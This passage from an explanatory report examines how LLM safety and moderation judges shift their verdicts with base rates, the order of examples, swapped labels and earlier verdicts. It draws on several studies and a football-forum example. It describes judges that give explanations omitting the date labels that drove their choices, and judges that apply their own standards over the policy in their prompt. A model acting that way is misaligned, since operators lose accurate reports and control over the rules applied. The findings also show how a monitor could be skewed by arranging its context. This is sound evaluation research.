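On an ordinary day, with a base rate of 5%, the comment has a 14% probability of being a violation. If half of all comments are violations, the same comment has a 75% probability. A judge that flags comments that are more likely than not to be violations should pass this one in the first case and flag it in the second. With a 5% base rate, it should flag a comment only when the evidence is more than 19 times as likely if the comment is a violation as if it is not.

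A history can justify such a shift if it is a fair sample of the comments the judge is going to see. Suppose the judge's knowledge of the forum is equivalent to having seen 100 past comments, 5 of them violations, and 11 of the next 12 comments really are violations. The estimated base rate rises from 5% to 14% (16 in 112), and the probability that the referee comment is a violation rises from 14% to 33%. If 46 of the next 50 comments were violations instead, that probability would be 61%. The calculation assumes that the verdicts in the history are correct, but when they are the judge's own, nobody has checked them.

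The effect of this kind of rational learning grows with the length of the history. Temkit found that the average shift was the same after 5 earlier answers as after 50, which does not fit gradual updating. This may not hold for every model, since in a follow-up the small Llama 3.2 3B shifted further after 50 answers than after 5.

A judge cannot reliably infer the rate of violations from a history that someone has selected or sorted. If an operator puts two violations and two permitted comments in the prompt, it does not follow that half the forum's comments are violations. If a filter has moved the worst comments to the front of the queue, the judge will see a long run of violations, and their rate will be too high for the comments that follow. A judge can legitimately learn from the content of demonstrations and their verdicts, but not from their proportions.

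Reordering the cases is a cleaner test than adding or removing them because it keeps their content and proportions the same. If the order carries no information, a rational judge reaches the same verdict in any order. Order does carry information when the cases appear in the sequence in which they arrived and conditions are changing. For example, if abuse surges after a match ends, the last twenty comments are a better guide to the next one than the twenty posted before the match. The operator can rule this out by shuffling the history and telling the judge it has been shuffled. Any recency effect that remains can't be justified as learning from the order.

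An accurate base rate helps with an uncertain fact, such as whether the member meant to threaten the referee, but it is irrelevant to whether the policy allows a joke about guide dogs. A member could fairly object if the answer to that policy question depended on how other people had behaved that afternoon.

Models respond to how much harmful text surrounds a sentence. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) had models search long prompts for harmful sentences. As the share of harmful sentences rose, the models' flags were correct more often, and the models also found a larger share of the harmful sentences. The higher base rate alone would make flags correct more often, but it would not help a model find a larger share of the harmful sentences if its threshold and its ability to recognise harm stayed fixed. The surrounding sentences therefore probably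 changed the threshold, that ability, or both.

A good test also includes a change that should alter the verdict, since a judge that ignored its prompt would pass every stability test. Weng and colleagues replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all in the expected direction, from unsafe to safe.

### Why the judge's own reasons are a poor test

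Experiments with misleading labels suggest that checking whether the judge's explanation mentions the earlier cases would miss most of their influence, although it would take less work. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They added a line stating that one text dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, and then swapped the dates. They call the resulting preference "recency bias", but it concerns the date label, not which text the judge read last.

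GPT-4o chose the first answer to the factual questions 72% of the time when that answer was labelled 2025, and 42% of the time when it was labelled 1950. The other date effects ranged from 4 to 16 percentage points. GPT-4o also favoured an answer by 18 points when the label named an expert instead of an unknown source. The judges never mentioned a label when explaining their choices, which they attributed to qualities such as clarity and completeness.

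Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the work to six judges. The date labels changed the choices of all six, by as much as 71 points for Claude 3 Haiku on the stories. Most of the judges never mentioned the dates, but on the factual questions Gemma 3 27B mentioned them in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 235B in 57%, and both still favoured the newer label. Explanations could also overstate a label's influence. The same two judges mentioned labels for the author's ethnicity in 25% and 46% of explanations, although those labels barely changed their choices.

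Both papers describe their main measure as the share of verdicts that flip, but they calculate it as the difference between two selection rates, which gives a signed shift. The true flip rate may be higher, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Neither paper reports identical reruns, and both relied on temperature zero to make the judges repeatable. With 100 pairs, a shift of 4 points could therefore be noise, but a shift of 30 points is very unlikely to be. None of the tasks involved safety, and all of the judges are now old.

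A recent model gave a similarly unhelpful explanation for a decision based on precedents. Yao and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about a guest who wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. The model refused the refund in all six runs when the prompt included three precedents labelled as denials, and granted it in all six when the same precedents were labelled as approvals. In the explanation that Yao and colleagues quote from the approval runs, the model cited the policy's rule on amenities that do not work, which was also in the prompt when it refused.

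## Does the order of worked examples in the prompt change the verdict?

Rearranging a few worked examples could turn GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, from a good classifier into one that did little better than guessing. Newer models are less sensitive to order, and in a 2026 test of 13 safety judges, even examples with wrong labels changed few verdicts. These results are hard to compare because the 2026 test did not vary the order of the examples, and most studies of order use film reviews, news topics or maths problems.

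### GPT-3 and the last label

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 label film reviews as positive or negative. Each prompt contained four reviews with their correct labels, followed by a new review. The researchers drew ten sets of four reviews and tried every possible order of each set. In a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters, changing the order could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. Guessing would have scored about 50%. With only two examples, a negative review followed by a positive one gave 88.5% accuracy, and the reverse order gave 51.3%.

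Two biases explain much of this. Majority-label bias favours the most common label among the examples, and recency bias favours the labels near the end. After two positive reviews and then two negative ones, GPT-3 strongly favoured "negative". After three positive reviews and then one negative, the last example outweighed the other three, and GPT-3 called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although half were positive. Recency bias also appeared when the answers were facts. GPT-3 repeated the answers from the last two examples 14 to 16 percentage points too often, and those from the first two about 8 points too often.

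GPT-3 could often tell positive reviews from negative ones even when its predictions were heavily skewed toward one label. With one prompt, the usual method of choosing the more probable label produced many false positives, but requiring a 68% probability to call a review positive gave 94% accuracy. In signal detection terms, the prompt had shifted the threshold (c) but left much of the ability to discriminate (d′) intact. Zhao and colleagues based a correction called contextual calibration on this finding.

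LM Studio's sample prompt puts its two permitted texts last, the same layout as the film prompt that pushed GPT-3 toward "negative". A judge with GPT-3's bias would pass too many comments under that layout, and its miss rate would rise.

### How a run of labels adds up

Training teaches a language model to predict the next word, and in ordinary text a word that has just appeared several times is likely to appear again. A model can therefore treat the labels in the worked examples as a pattern to continue as well as information about the task. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) followed an open model in two sizes, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, through training and found that both copied a repeated label from the earliest stage examined. The ability to look up the label of examples in the same class as the new item appeared last, and only in the larger model.

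A simplified judge shows how position comes in. Suppose the football club puts four demonstrations in its prompt. Let y be +1 for an example labelled as a violation and −1 for a permitted one, and let w be the weight that the judge gives to each position:

log-odds of a flag = s + w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + w₃y₃ + w₄y₄

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of a flag divided by the chance of a pass, so zero means a 50% chance of a flag. The term s is the judge's leaning on the comment when the prompt has no examples. If the four weights are equal, two violations and two permitted comments cancel out in any order, and the examples can move the verdict only if one label outnumbers the other, which is majority-label bias. If later examples have larger weights, order matters too.

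If the four examples have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 from first to last, putting the violations first and the permitted comments last adds −0.9 to the log-odds of a flag, and the opposite order adds +0.9. If the referee comment is exactly borderline (s = 0), the judge flags it 29% of the time in the first order and 71% in the second. It flags an explicit death threat (s = 3) 89% of the time in the first order and 98% in the second, so the operator would rarely notice a difference. A real judge's verdict also depends on what the examples say, which this sum ignores, but the sum shows why an order effect can be large on close calls and hard to notice on clear ones.

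Some newer models have components that counteract a bias toward the last label in the prompt. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, rearranging twelve examples left the average margin between the labels unchanged. The researchers then disabled 24 attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one place in the text to another, and the model began to favour whichever label came last. Those heads had been cancelling the recency bias. The cancellation holds on average, so the margin on individual prompts may still shift either way.

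### Good orders do not transfer

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that an example order that works well in one model can work badly in another. They ran four examples in all 24 orders through several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. One order gave 88.7% accuracy in the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% in the next size down. Between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, the correlation between the orders' scores was only 0.05. An operator therefore can't learn which orders to avoid in one model and assume the same holds for others, as they could if every model had GPT-3's recency bias to the same degree.

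They also grouped the orders by their sequence of labels, such as two negatives and then two positives. The rankings of these sequences again looked random from one model to the next, whereas a recency bias common to all models would have made the same sequences perform badly in every model. Most of the failing prompts produced unbalanced labels, as a shifted decision threshold would. Contextual calibration raised accuracy, but the spread between orders stayed large, so a shifted threshold does not fully explain it.

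Larger models varied less between prompts on easy tasks. On film reviews, the typical spread between prompts was 10.7 percentage points for the 2.7-billion GPT-3 and 0.6 for the 175-billion one. The larger model's spread was still 7.3 points on the harder task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where it averaged only 71%.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, asked how much order matters compared with the choice of examples. They drew ten sets of examples for each task and put each set through ten orders, which gives a ten-by-ten grid of accuracies a(i, j) for set i in order j. They then took two averages:

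order sensitivity = average over sets i of the standard deviation of a(i, j) across orders j

selection sensitivity = average over orders j of the standard deviation of a(i, j) across sets i

Order sensitivity was 0.0197 and selection sensitivity was 0.0225, or about 2.0 and 2.3 percentage points of accuracy. An operator who chooses examples carefully but orders them at random therefore leaves a nearly equal source of variation uncontrolled. Changing the examples mattered only 9% more than reordering them on classification tasks, which are the closest to a safety judge's work, and 46% more on open-ended tasks.

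Good orders did not transfer between tasks either. On one set of maths problems, average accuracy was 40.0% with a random order and 43.9% with the best order for that set. The best order from a different set of maths problems also gave 40.0%.

The average spread of two points is far smaller than the collapses of 2021, but some individual effects were large. GPT-5 Nano, the only commercial model in the study, had a spread of 6.1 points when sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 topics and 1.1 points on multiple-choice exam questions. The other models were open ones with at most 27 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest judges now in use. Li and colleagues don't report rerunning identical prompts, so some of the spread may be ordinary noise. Accuracy can also stay the same when a judge's threshold shifts.

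The effect of example order also depends on the type of answer. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) rearranged examples for Google's Gemini Pro and Flash models. At most 0.5% of answers to maths problems changed, but between 32% and 54% of answers to programming tasks did. A maths problem has one correct answer, while many different programs can do the same job, so the examples can influence which one the model writes. A safety verdict has only two possible values, which makes it more like a maths answer than a program, but in a close case the policy does not clearly require either value. Order could therefore have little effect on the verdicts for most of a forum's comments and a strong effect on the few that people argue about.

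### Order in content moderation

Several studies have rearranged examples in tasks closer to safety oversight. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) used language models to detect illicit promotion online and measured how much their scores varied across random orders of the same examples. For yes-or-no decisions, order mattered most with few examples, and its effect shrank quickly as more were added. Zhao and colleagues had found that GPT-3's results could still vary widely between prompts with sixteen examples, so adding examples may reduce variation more in newer models than in older ones.

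However, operators have reasons to keep the list short. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a way to decide whether an LLM judge can replace human annotators, uses five examples in its prompts because most results changed little beyond three to five. A short list is cheaper and nearly as accurate on average, but it is also where the order of examples matters most.

Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco (2025), in *Learning from Disagreement*, tested whether example order affects how models judge sexism, hate speech and offensive language. They used six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and five collections of social media posts. Each prompt held ten harmless and ten toxic examples. The researchers either put all the harmless examples before the toxic ones or shuffled all twenty. They ran this comparison separately with posts on which human annotators disagreed strongly, posts with moderate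 disagreement, and posts picked at random.

Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco scored the models by macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed and wrongly flagged posts and gives equal weight to the toxic and harmless classes. The smallest Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, scored higher with the shuffled examples in 13 of 15 comparisons. The 8-billion model scored higher with the toxic examples last in 14 of 15, by as much as 0.144. The 70-billion model scored higher with the shuffled examples in seven comparisons, higher with the toxic examples last in seven, and the same in one. They conclude that the best order depends on a model's size, but results from two families of models are weak evidence for a general rule.

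The scores alone do not show whether the models became stricter or more lenient. Combined with the number of posts in each class, however, they determine the error rates up to rounding. Two of the larger differences look like this:

| Model and posts | Order of the examples | Harmless posts flagged | Toxic posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, posts from Gab | Toxic last | 30% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, posts from Gab | Shuffled | 13% | 37% |
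| Llama 3 8B, tweets | Toxic last | 37% | 16% |
| Llama 3 8B, tweets | Shuffled | 66% | 3% |

With ten toxic examples at the end of the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter model flagged more posts, as recency bias predicts, but the 8-billion-parameter model flagged fewer. Each model's direction was consistent across all 15 of its comparisons. Research on human judges would call the smaller model's shift toward the last labels assimilation.

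The evidence is limited because each collection of posts had only one shuffled order, and a few entries in the published results repeat exactly, which may be a copying error. The researchers also counted replies in the wrong format as "harmless", so part of the shift may come from how well the models followed instructions. Even so, a club that rearranged its examples to make a judge stricter could easily make it more lenient. With either shift in the table, switching from one order to the other on a real forum would roughly halve or double the number of harmless posts that moderators have to look at.

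Examples can also distort verdicts in ways that reordering them will not fix. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) tested pairs of labels, including "safe" and "unsafe", mainly on diffusion models, which fill in text over several passes rather than strictly from left to right. Some models gave nearly the same label to everything, and when this bias was strong enough, no order of the examples removed it. One model leaned toward "safe" with no examples in the prompt and toward "unsafe" with some. Some of the shifts went against both the last label in the examples and the most common one. A tester who only reordered the examples would find that model stable, and would need a prompt without examples to see the problem.

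The balance of labels can be studied separately from their order. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the order of four example verdicts fixed and varied how many were "yes" and how many "no", for a judge that graded answers to questions about videos. It reports a directional, asymmetric bias, which suggests that extra "yes" examples and extra "no" examples do not have equal and opposite effects. Each unbalanced mixture came from a single set of four examples, so their content may explain some of the difference.

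### Safety judges that ignore their examples

The evidence from dedicated tests of safety judges looks quite different. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, from small open models to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three, including gpt-oss-safeguard, were built for safety classification. The judges decided whether a message to a chatbot, or the chatbot's answer, was safe. The study ran each test five times to keep noise low.

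The researchers compared three prompts: one with no examples, one with two to four correctly labelled examples, and one with the labels "safe" and "unsafe" swapped. They used three collections of test items. One had 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, with harmless requests written to look like harmful ones. Another had 194 English requests that turned on slang or events from after July 2025, later than most of the judges' training data. The third was a sample of 1,000 from Sorry-Bench, a public test in which the judge decides whether a chatbot complied with a harmful request. The average F1 scores were:

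| Examples in the prompt | Multilingual requests | Requests with new slang or events | Sorry-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Correct labels | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Swapped labels | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Correct examples helped a little on two of the collections and hurt slightly on the third, Sorry-Bench. Swapped labels made almost no difference on the first two but cut the average on Sorry-Bench by 0.12. Four of the weaker judges (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Tiny Aya, Command A and Command R) accounted for most of that drop. Ten judges gave usable results on Sorry-Bench, so if the other six had not changed at all, these four would have lost an average of about 0.30. Wrong examples therefore mislead some judges badly, even though the average drop is small.

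The same judges did use other material in the prompt when they needed it. Explaining the new slang or event raised the average F1 on those requests by 0.06, and Command A's by 0.19. Explanations that belonged to a different request caused no significant drop. Explanations did not consistently help on the multilingual requests, probably because most judges already knew the regional terms.

Across the tests with examples and explanations, the judges kept more than 80% of their verdicts on the multilingual requests. Verdicts changed about twice as often on the requests with new slang or events. They also changed more often when a request contained a word that is rare in a large sample of web text. Alloula and colleagues conclude that judges mainly change their verdicts where their prior knowledge is weak. Word frequency is a rough measure of knowledge, though, since a common word can acquire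 a new meaning that the judge has never encountered.

### What a strong prior protects

Alloula and colleagues did not test order, but they swapped the examples' labels, which can change the last label just as reversing the examples would. If a prompt has two unsafe examples followed by two safe ones, swapping the labels turns "unsafe, unsafe, safe, safe" into "safe, safe, unsafe, unsafe". A judge that followed the last label, as GPT-3 did, would have changed many verdicts after the swap, but most of the judges they tested did not.

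That makes a GPT-3-sized order effect unlikely in the stronger judges, but a smaller one could remain, since a judge that keeps more than 80% of its verdicts can still change almost a fifth of them. The judges were also told to give only a label, so the results may not apply to judges that reason at length.

The simplified judge can reconcile most of the evidence. In 2021, GPT-3 had little training in following a user's intent, so it had to infer the task from the examples in the prompt. Its own leaning, s, was weak and the weights on the examples were large. A current safety judge has been trained extensively on what its developer considers harmful, so s is large for most content and a few labels cannot overturn it. The examples could still affect the verdict for the four weak judges on Sorry-Bench and for requests with unfamiliar slang. However, none of these studies tests this explanation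 by reordering the examples for a strong safety judge on borderline content.

A strong prior also has a drawback, because it can keep a judge from following the policy in its prompt. When Alloula and colleagues removed the safety policy from the prompt, the judges' accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that they had been applying their own standards. The researchers then changed the policy. One version treated all mentions of self-harm as safe and all sexual content as unsafe, and another treated even neutral information on sensitive topics as unsafe. On the multilingual requests, the judges should have changed over 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5%.

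The football club could run into the same problem. Its policy allows insults, and it may include "That ref needs a guide dog" as a permitted example because most developers would draw the line elsewhere. A judge with a strong tendency to treat such jokes as abuse may flag them regardless of the example or its position in the prompt. Without that tendency, the judge can learn the club's rule from the example, but the example's position may then also affect the verdict, so order can do the most harm in the cases where examples are most useful.

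Judges can adapt to some policy changes. When the policy declared any mention of a ball sport unsafe, most judges scored above 95% on texts about sport and other everyday topics. The judges in Weng and colleagues' test also followed a switch from a strict policy to a lenient one, but that was a much larger change of policy. The words "safe" and "unsafe" also seem to make judges keep applying the old standard. When Alloula and colleagues used the labels "A" and "B" instead, with the same requests and definitions, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to a new policy. It is unknown whether neutral labels would also make the judges more sensitive to the order of their examples.

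Across the 13 judges, how readily a judge followed a changed policy did not correlate significantly with how readily it changed verdicts because of examples or explanations, and neither predicted accuracy. Judges that changed verdicts more readily in response to correct examples and explanations also tended to be more affected by wrong or irrelevant ones. An operator with unusual rules therefore has reason to write them into the policy, choose a judge that follows it, and add examples only where a test shows that they help.

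## Do a judge's earlier verdicts change the next one?

When a judge grades many comments in one session, its earlier verdicts stay in the conversation unchecked, including any mistaken ones. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested whether those verdicts affect the next one. They had five small models grade the harm in social media comments in one task and students' short answers in another, in batches of 25 items. Partway through a batch, they replaced the verdicts the model had already written with verdicts from another batch and left the texts of the items unchanged. This changed between 7% and 23% of decisions on the next item.

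A judge's earlier verdicts can change the next one, though the direction of the effect is less clear. The largest study of the question reports that judges follow the majority of the earlier answers, but its data mostly suggest that they go against it.

### Histories of mostly "yes" or mostly "no"

Temkit tested twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and four open models small enough to run on a local machine, and collected 84,088 responses to yes-or-no questions in three domains: whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. Each domain had 21 test items: seven clearly good, seven clearly bad and seven borderline. The models saw each item either with no history or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with their answers, and every condition ran ten times. The answers in a history were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly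 split.

Temkit supplied the earlier answers, all of them correct, and presented them in the conversation as the model's own. This keeps the experiment controlled because every model sees the same kind of history, but it also makes the histories resemble demonstrations. The experiment doesn't test how a judge responds to its own earlier mistakes, which might be what an operator worries about most.

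The overall flip rate was 15.3%, and code review shifted the most. The evidence for an average shift in content moderation, the domain closest to safety oversight, is weak because the confidence interval just touches zero. Individual verdicts could still reverse completely. In a fresh context, GPT-4.1 Nano judged the comment "This company is terrible and their CEO should be ashamed" inappropriate ten times out of ten. After ten earlier answers, most of them "no", it judged the comment appropriate ten times out of ten. Temkit picked this example because the shift was so large, but four other borderline comments showed the same shift.

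Verdicts shifted more on close calls than on other items. Before Temkit added the twelfth model, the average shift was 0.127 on the items where a model's fresh verdicts varied most and 0.041 on those where they never varied. Temkit also reports a correlation of 0.47 between a model's uncertainty about an item and the size of the shift in either direction, but chance produces part of that correlation. If a model returns "yes" exactly half the time and the history has no effect, two sets of ten runs will still differ by about 18 percentage points on average. The average shifts are more reliable evidence because chance differences in opposite directions cancel out.

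Temkit's ambiguity labels did not predict well where the models were unsure. In 79% of the cases Temkit had labelled ambiguous, the model gave the same verdict every time it judged the case in a fresh context. An operator who wants to protect close calls would have to find them by running the judge repeatedly.

### Toward the majority or away from it?

Temkit concludes that the history pulls a model toward its prevailing answer, which would be assimilation. The conclusion depends on the sign of a score, defined as follows:

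score = Pr(m | history) − Pr(m | fresh context)

Here m is the majority answer in the history. For balanced histories, which have no majority, Temkit uses "no". A positive score is thus a move toward the majority. The averages for the first 11 models were:

| Earlier answers | Answer counted (m) | Average score | Change in the chance of "yes", taken literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | "no" | −0.107 | up 10.7 points |
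| Half and half | "no" | −0.097 | up 9.7 points |
| 90% "yes" | "yes" | +0.049 | up 4.9 points |

With the twelfth model added, the first figure becomes the −0.113 that Temkit reads as a move toward "no". A caption in the paper likewise says that negative scores mean conforming. That would be right if the score were the change in the chance of "yes". Histories full of one answer would then have pushed the verdicts toward that answer.

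The paper's details rule out this reading, at least where they let us check it. After a mostly-"no" history, the comment about the CEO went from ten "no" verdicts to ten "yes" verdicts, and its score is −1.00. If the score were the change in the chance of "yes", it would be +1.00, so the calculation follows the formula.

GPT-4.1 Nano's results on code give a second check. In a fresh context, the model gave "yes" an average probability of only 0.13, so the average probability of "no" could rise by at most 0.13. In a follow-up on the same task, Nano and Llama 3.2 3B had average scores between −0.36 and −0.39 after histories that leaned toward "no". Nano had room for a shift that large only toward "yes", which is consistent with the rise in its "yes" answers after either kind of history.

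Taken literally, the averages combine a general leniency with a contrast effect. The leniency is that the chance of "yes" rose after both kinds of lopsided history, by about 8 points on average. The contrast is that the chance of "yes" was about 6 points higher after mostly-"no" histories than after mostly-"yes" ones. A statistical model in the paper's appendix, which estimates the scores separately for each type of item, gives a larger contrast of about 17 points on the items that Temkit called ambiguous. On those items, the chance of "yes" rose by 21 points after mostly-"no" histories, 16 points after balanced ones and 4 points after mostly-"yes" ones.

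Balanced and mostly-"yes" histories barely changed the judge's verdicts on clearly bad items. On a forum, such a judge would become more forgiving of rude comments as the session went on but would still catch plain threats.

Some of the leniency may be legitimate learning. In a fresh context, Nano approved only 13% of all the code samples, although a third were clearly good. A judge that strict can learn from a few correct examples of what passes. But such learning does not explain the contrast, because correct rejections give a judge no reason to approve more borderline items than it would after correct approvals.

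Two of Temkit's other findings also look different once the sign is corrected. Temkit reports that negative histories have about one and a half times the effect of positive ones and attributes this to a bias toward "no". If the literal reading is right, the difference arises because leniency and contrast add up after a run of "no" and partly cancel after a run of "yes".

Temkit also ranks the models by their average score across all three histories and finds that larger models within a family are usually less affected. That average mixes scores that count "no" with scores that count "yes", so large shifts in opposite directions could cancel out and leave a model near zero. The ranking is therefore little help in judging which models are safe to use in long sessions. Temkit describes Qwen3 4B as the only significantly contrarian model, but its average is positive, which under the formula means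 a move toward the history.

Later versions have not settled the question. Temkit's summary, published with the data, describes the effect as assimilation rather than contrast. The paper now describes a mixture in which models follow the history when it matches the correct answer and resist it otherwise, but it still interprets the main averages as before. The responses are public, so anyone can resolve the question by counting the "yes" answers after each kind of history.

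The size of the effect also depends on how verdicts were extracted from the responses. The extraction program originally looked for "no" before "yes", and correcting this changed 1,643 verdicts from "no" to "yes". About 7% of the responses still yield no clear verdict, most often in fresh contexts. Temkit tested the two most extreme assumptions about these missing verdicts, which put the overall standardised effect, reported as −0.17, between −0.025 and −0.32. A small effect is therefore hard to rule out, though neither extreme is likely.

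### Is 15.3% more than noise?

The 15.3% should be compared with the share of items whose majority verdict changes between two sets of ten fresh runs. Temkit does not report that share, but fresh verdicts agree with their majority 96.9% of the time, which limits how large the noise can be. In the worst case, all the disagreement comes from items on which a model is evenly split. About 8% of items would then be evenly split, and their majority verdicts would differ between two sets of runs about half the time. Noise would therefore account for at most about 4 of the 15.3 points, so most of the changes are real.

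Xie and Alanwar tested five main models, with between 4 and 9 billion parameters, that read 25 items in one prompt and then wrote 25 verdicts in a row. On 2,000 social media comments, putting the same comments into new random batches changed between 13% and 16% of the harm decisions, depending on the model. To measure the noise, they also made trivial changes to the prompt, such as renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction, and these changed 4% to 7% of the decisions. So roughly one comment in eleven got a different verdict because of the comments around it or its place among them. Four larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, were affected less on average, but one in ten of their decisions still changed across the harm and grading tasks.

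The edits to the unfinished batches show that both the other items' texts and their verdicts affect the judge's decisions. Replacing the texts while keeping the verdicts changed 9% to 26% of decisions, about as many as replacing the verdicts. Shuffling the verdicts the judge had already written changed 5% to 19%, and lowering by one level every verdict not already at the lowest changed 8% to 54%. Replacing the verdicts with those the model gives to the same items in a fresh context changed only 2% to 12%. Xie and Alanwar do not report how many decisions moved toward the edited verdicts, so these figures do not show whether the judge copies its earlier verdicts.

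Decisions made with high confidence changed less often, but they still changed. Across both tasks, when a model had low confidence about an item in a fresh context, its decision changed between batches 14% to 38% of the time, compared with 6% to 21% when it had high confidence. On star ratings for reviews, which were easy for the models, only 3% to 4% of decisions changed.

Batching also made some judges more lenient. Gemma 4 flagged 49% of the harm task's comments when it judged them one at a time and 31% in batches, and Granite 3.3 went from 59% to 43%. Three of the four larger models also flagged fewer comments in batches. But GLM-4 flagged 48% either way, and Qwen3 4B flagged slightly more in batches. In an earlier sample of comments that targeted a race, Gemma flagged 58% one at a time and 35% in batches, whereas GLM-4 flagged more in batches. Batching could therefore greatly weaken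 a platform's protection against racist abuse or somewhat strengthen it, depending on the judge.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility (2026)* found a similar effect when a judge checked one answer against many criteria at once. A 3-billion-parameter model became more lenient, while a 20-billion-parameter model changed much less. Judges thus often become more lenient when they work through several questions together, but many do not.

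The other items in a batch seem to change how a judge assesses particular items, not just its overall threshold for flagging. An operator could correct a shifted threshold, and Xie and Alanwar tried this by adjusting the batched verdicts until each judge flagged as many items as it did in fresh contexts. They compared the fresh verdicts with the majority verdict over fifteen different batches, which averages out most of the chance variation between batches. After the adjustment, 82% of the disagreement remained. A change of threshold accounted for about half of the disagreement only for Gemma and Granite on harmful comments. The effect of instructions on refusals had suggested that earlier cases would mostly shift the threshold, but for batches that guess was largely wrong.

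In a batch, the judge has read all 25 texts before it writes its first verdict, unlike in a conversation where it gives one verdict at a time. Temkit's only test of a judge reading its own verdicts in an ordinary conversation used three small models, which judged all 21 items of a domain in a row. In one version, the clearly good items came first, then the ambiguous ones, then the clearly bad ones. The share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fifteenth item, which Temkit at first presented as a self-reinforcing bias.

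However, any competent judge would produce that pattern, because every item from the fifteenth onward was bad. The later version of the paper states that the design cannot separate the two explanations. Verdicts in the sorted conversation showed no significant overall shift from verdicts on the same items in fresh contexts, but verdicts in a conversation that mixed good and bad items did. This suggests that balancing a batch may not restore the verdicts given in fresh contexts.

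### Five turns or fifty, first or last

In Temkit's experiment, fifty earlier answers moved the verdicts no further than five did. In Xie and Alanwar's batches, the number of items made a small difference. With five items in a prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from those made in fresh contexts, and with fifty, 12% to 23% did. Cutting batches from fifty comments to five would therefore remove only a small part of the problem.

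It is less clear why the curve is flat. Temkit takes it as a sign that the model quickly detects a pattern in the earlier verdicts and then stops updating. But much of the shift also appeared after balanced histories, which contain no such pattern, so the presence of a conversation may matter more than the verdicts in it.

The same problem affects Temkit's test of position. Two models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, reviewed code after 50 earlier answers, of which 45 were balanced and five leaned toward "no". Temkit put those five at the start, at the end or at even intervals. The average scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, differences well within chance, and Temkit concludes that any five turns are enough wherever they occur. But balanced histories of 50 turns, with no added run of "no", produced scores of −0.30 and −0.45 in the two models. Their average is about the same as the result with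 the five extra turns, so there is no sign that those turns had an effect in any position.

The test is evidence against a strong recency effect, though only in two small models on one task. If the last few verdicts had dominated, as the last labels did for GPT-3, a run of "no" at the end would have produced a clearly different result from a run at the start followed by 45 balanced answers, but it did not. The test could have missed a weak recency effect, or an effect that appears only in close calls.

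In Xie and Alanwar's batches, however, order mattered a good deal. When a new random batch changed a decision, 62% to 80% of the change came from the order of the other items, and much less came from which items they were. Rearranging most of an item's neighbours changed 4% of decisions when the item was in the first slot, where the judge has not yet written any verdicts, and about 10% to 12% in later slots. This is consistent with the judge's own verdicts carrying part of the effect. These results don't establish a recency effect, because they don't show that the nearest neighbours matter most.

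### Good documents make the next one look worse

Contrast has also appeared in the grading of search results, a task far from safety. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had four models score how well short passages answered a query, on a scale from 0 to 3. Each batch ended with passages that human assessors had scored 2, which followed passages scored 3 in one version and 0 in the other. The final passages were identical in both versions, so any difference in their scores had to come from the earlier passages.

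GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller of two Llama 2 models gave lower scores to passages that came after excellent ones, in every combination of batch lengths. With four passages before and four after, GPT-4's drop in scores was significant on nine of the ten queries. Researchers call this effect threshold priming because they think the first documents set the standard for the rest. An earlier experiment had found the same effect in human assessors.

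The paper's abstract describes the result as holding for every model and batch length, but the larger Llama 2 model is an exception. It showed a clear contrast effect with four passages before and four after, but on the same task the effect disappeared when eight passages followed instead of four. With eight before and eight after, the effect reversed, and excellent passages raised the scores of the ones that followed. The reversal was barely significant (p = 0.049) and may be chance.

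The design does not separate the effect of the earlier texts from the effect of the earlier verdicts. A judge that reads four excellent passages also gives them high scores, and either the passages or the scores could make the next passage look poor. The design also had no fresh-context condition, so the excellent passages may have lowered later scores, or the irrelevant ones may have raised them.

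In a follow-up, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to weaken threshold priming by telling the judge to imitate a personality. A highly agreeable persona reduced the effect in all eight test configurations for both Llama 3 models and in none for GPT-3.5, which did best with an emotionally stable one. They measured only the absolute difference between the two average scores, so their results don't show whether the models still showed contrast, and a judge that gave every passage a 2 would do perfectly on this measure. They did not test whether any persona made the scores more accurate. All the models in both experiments are several generations old.

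### Why both directions occur

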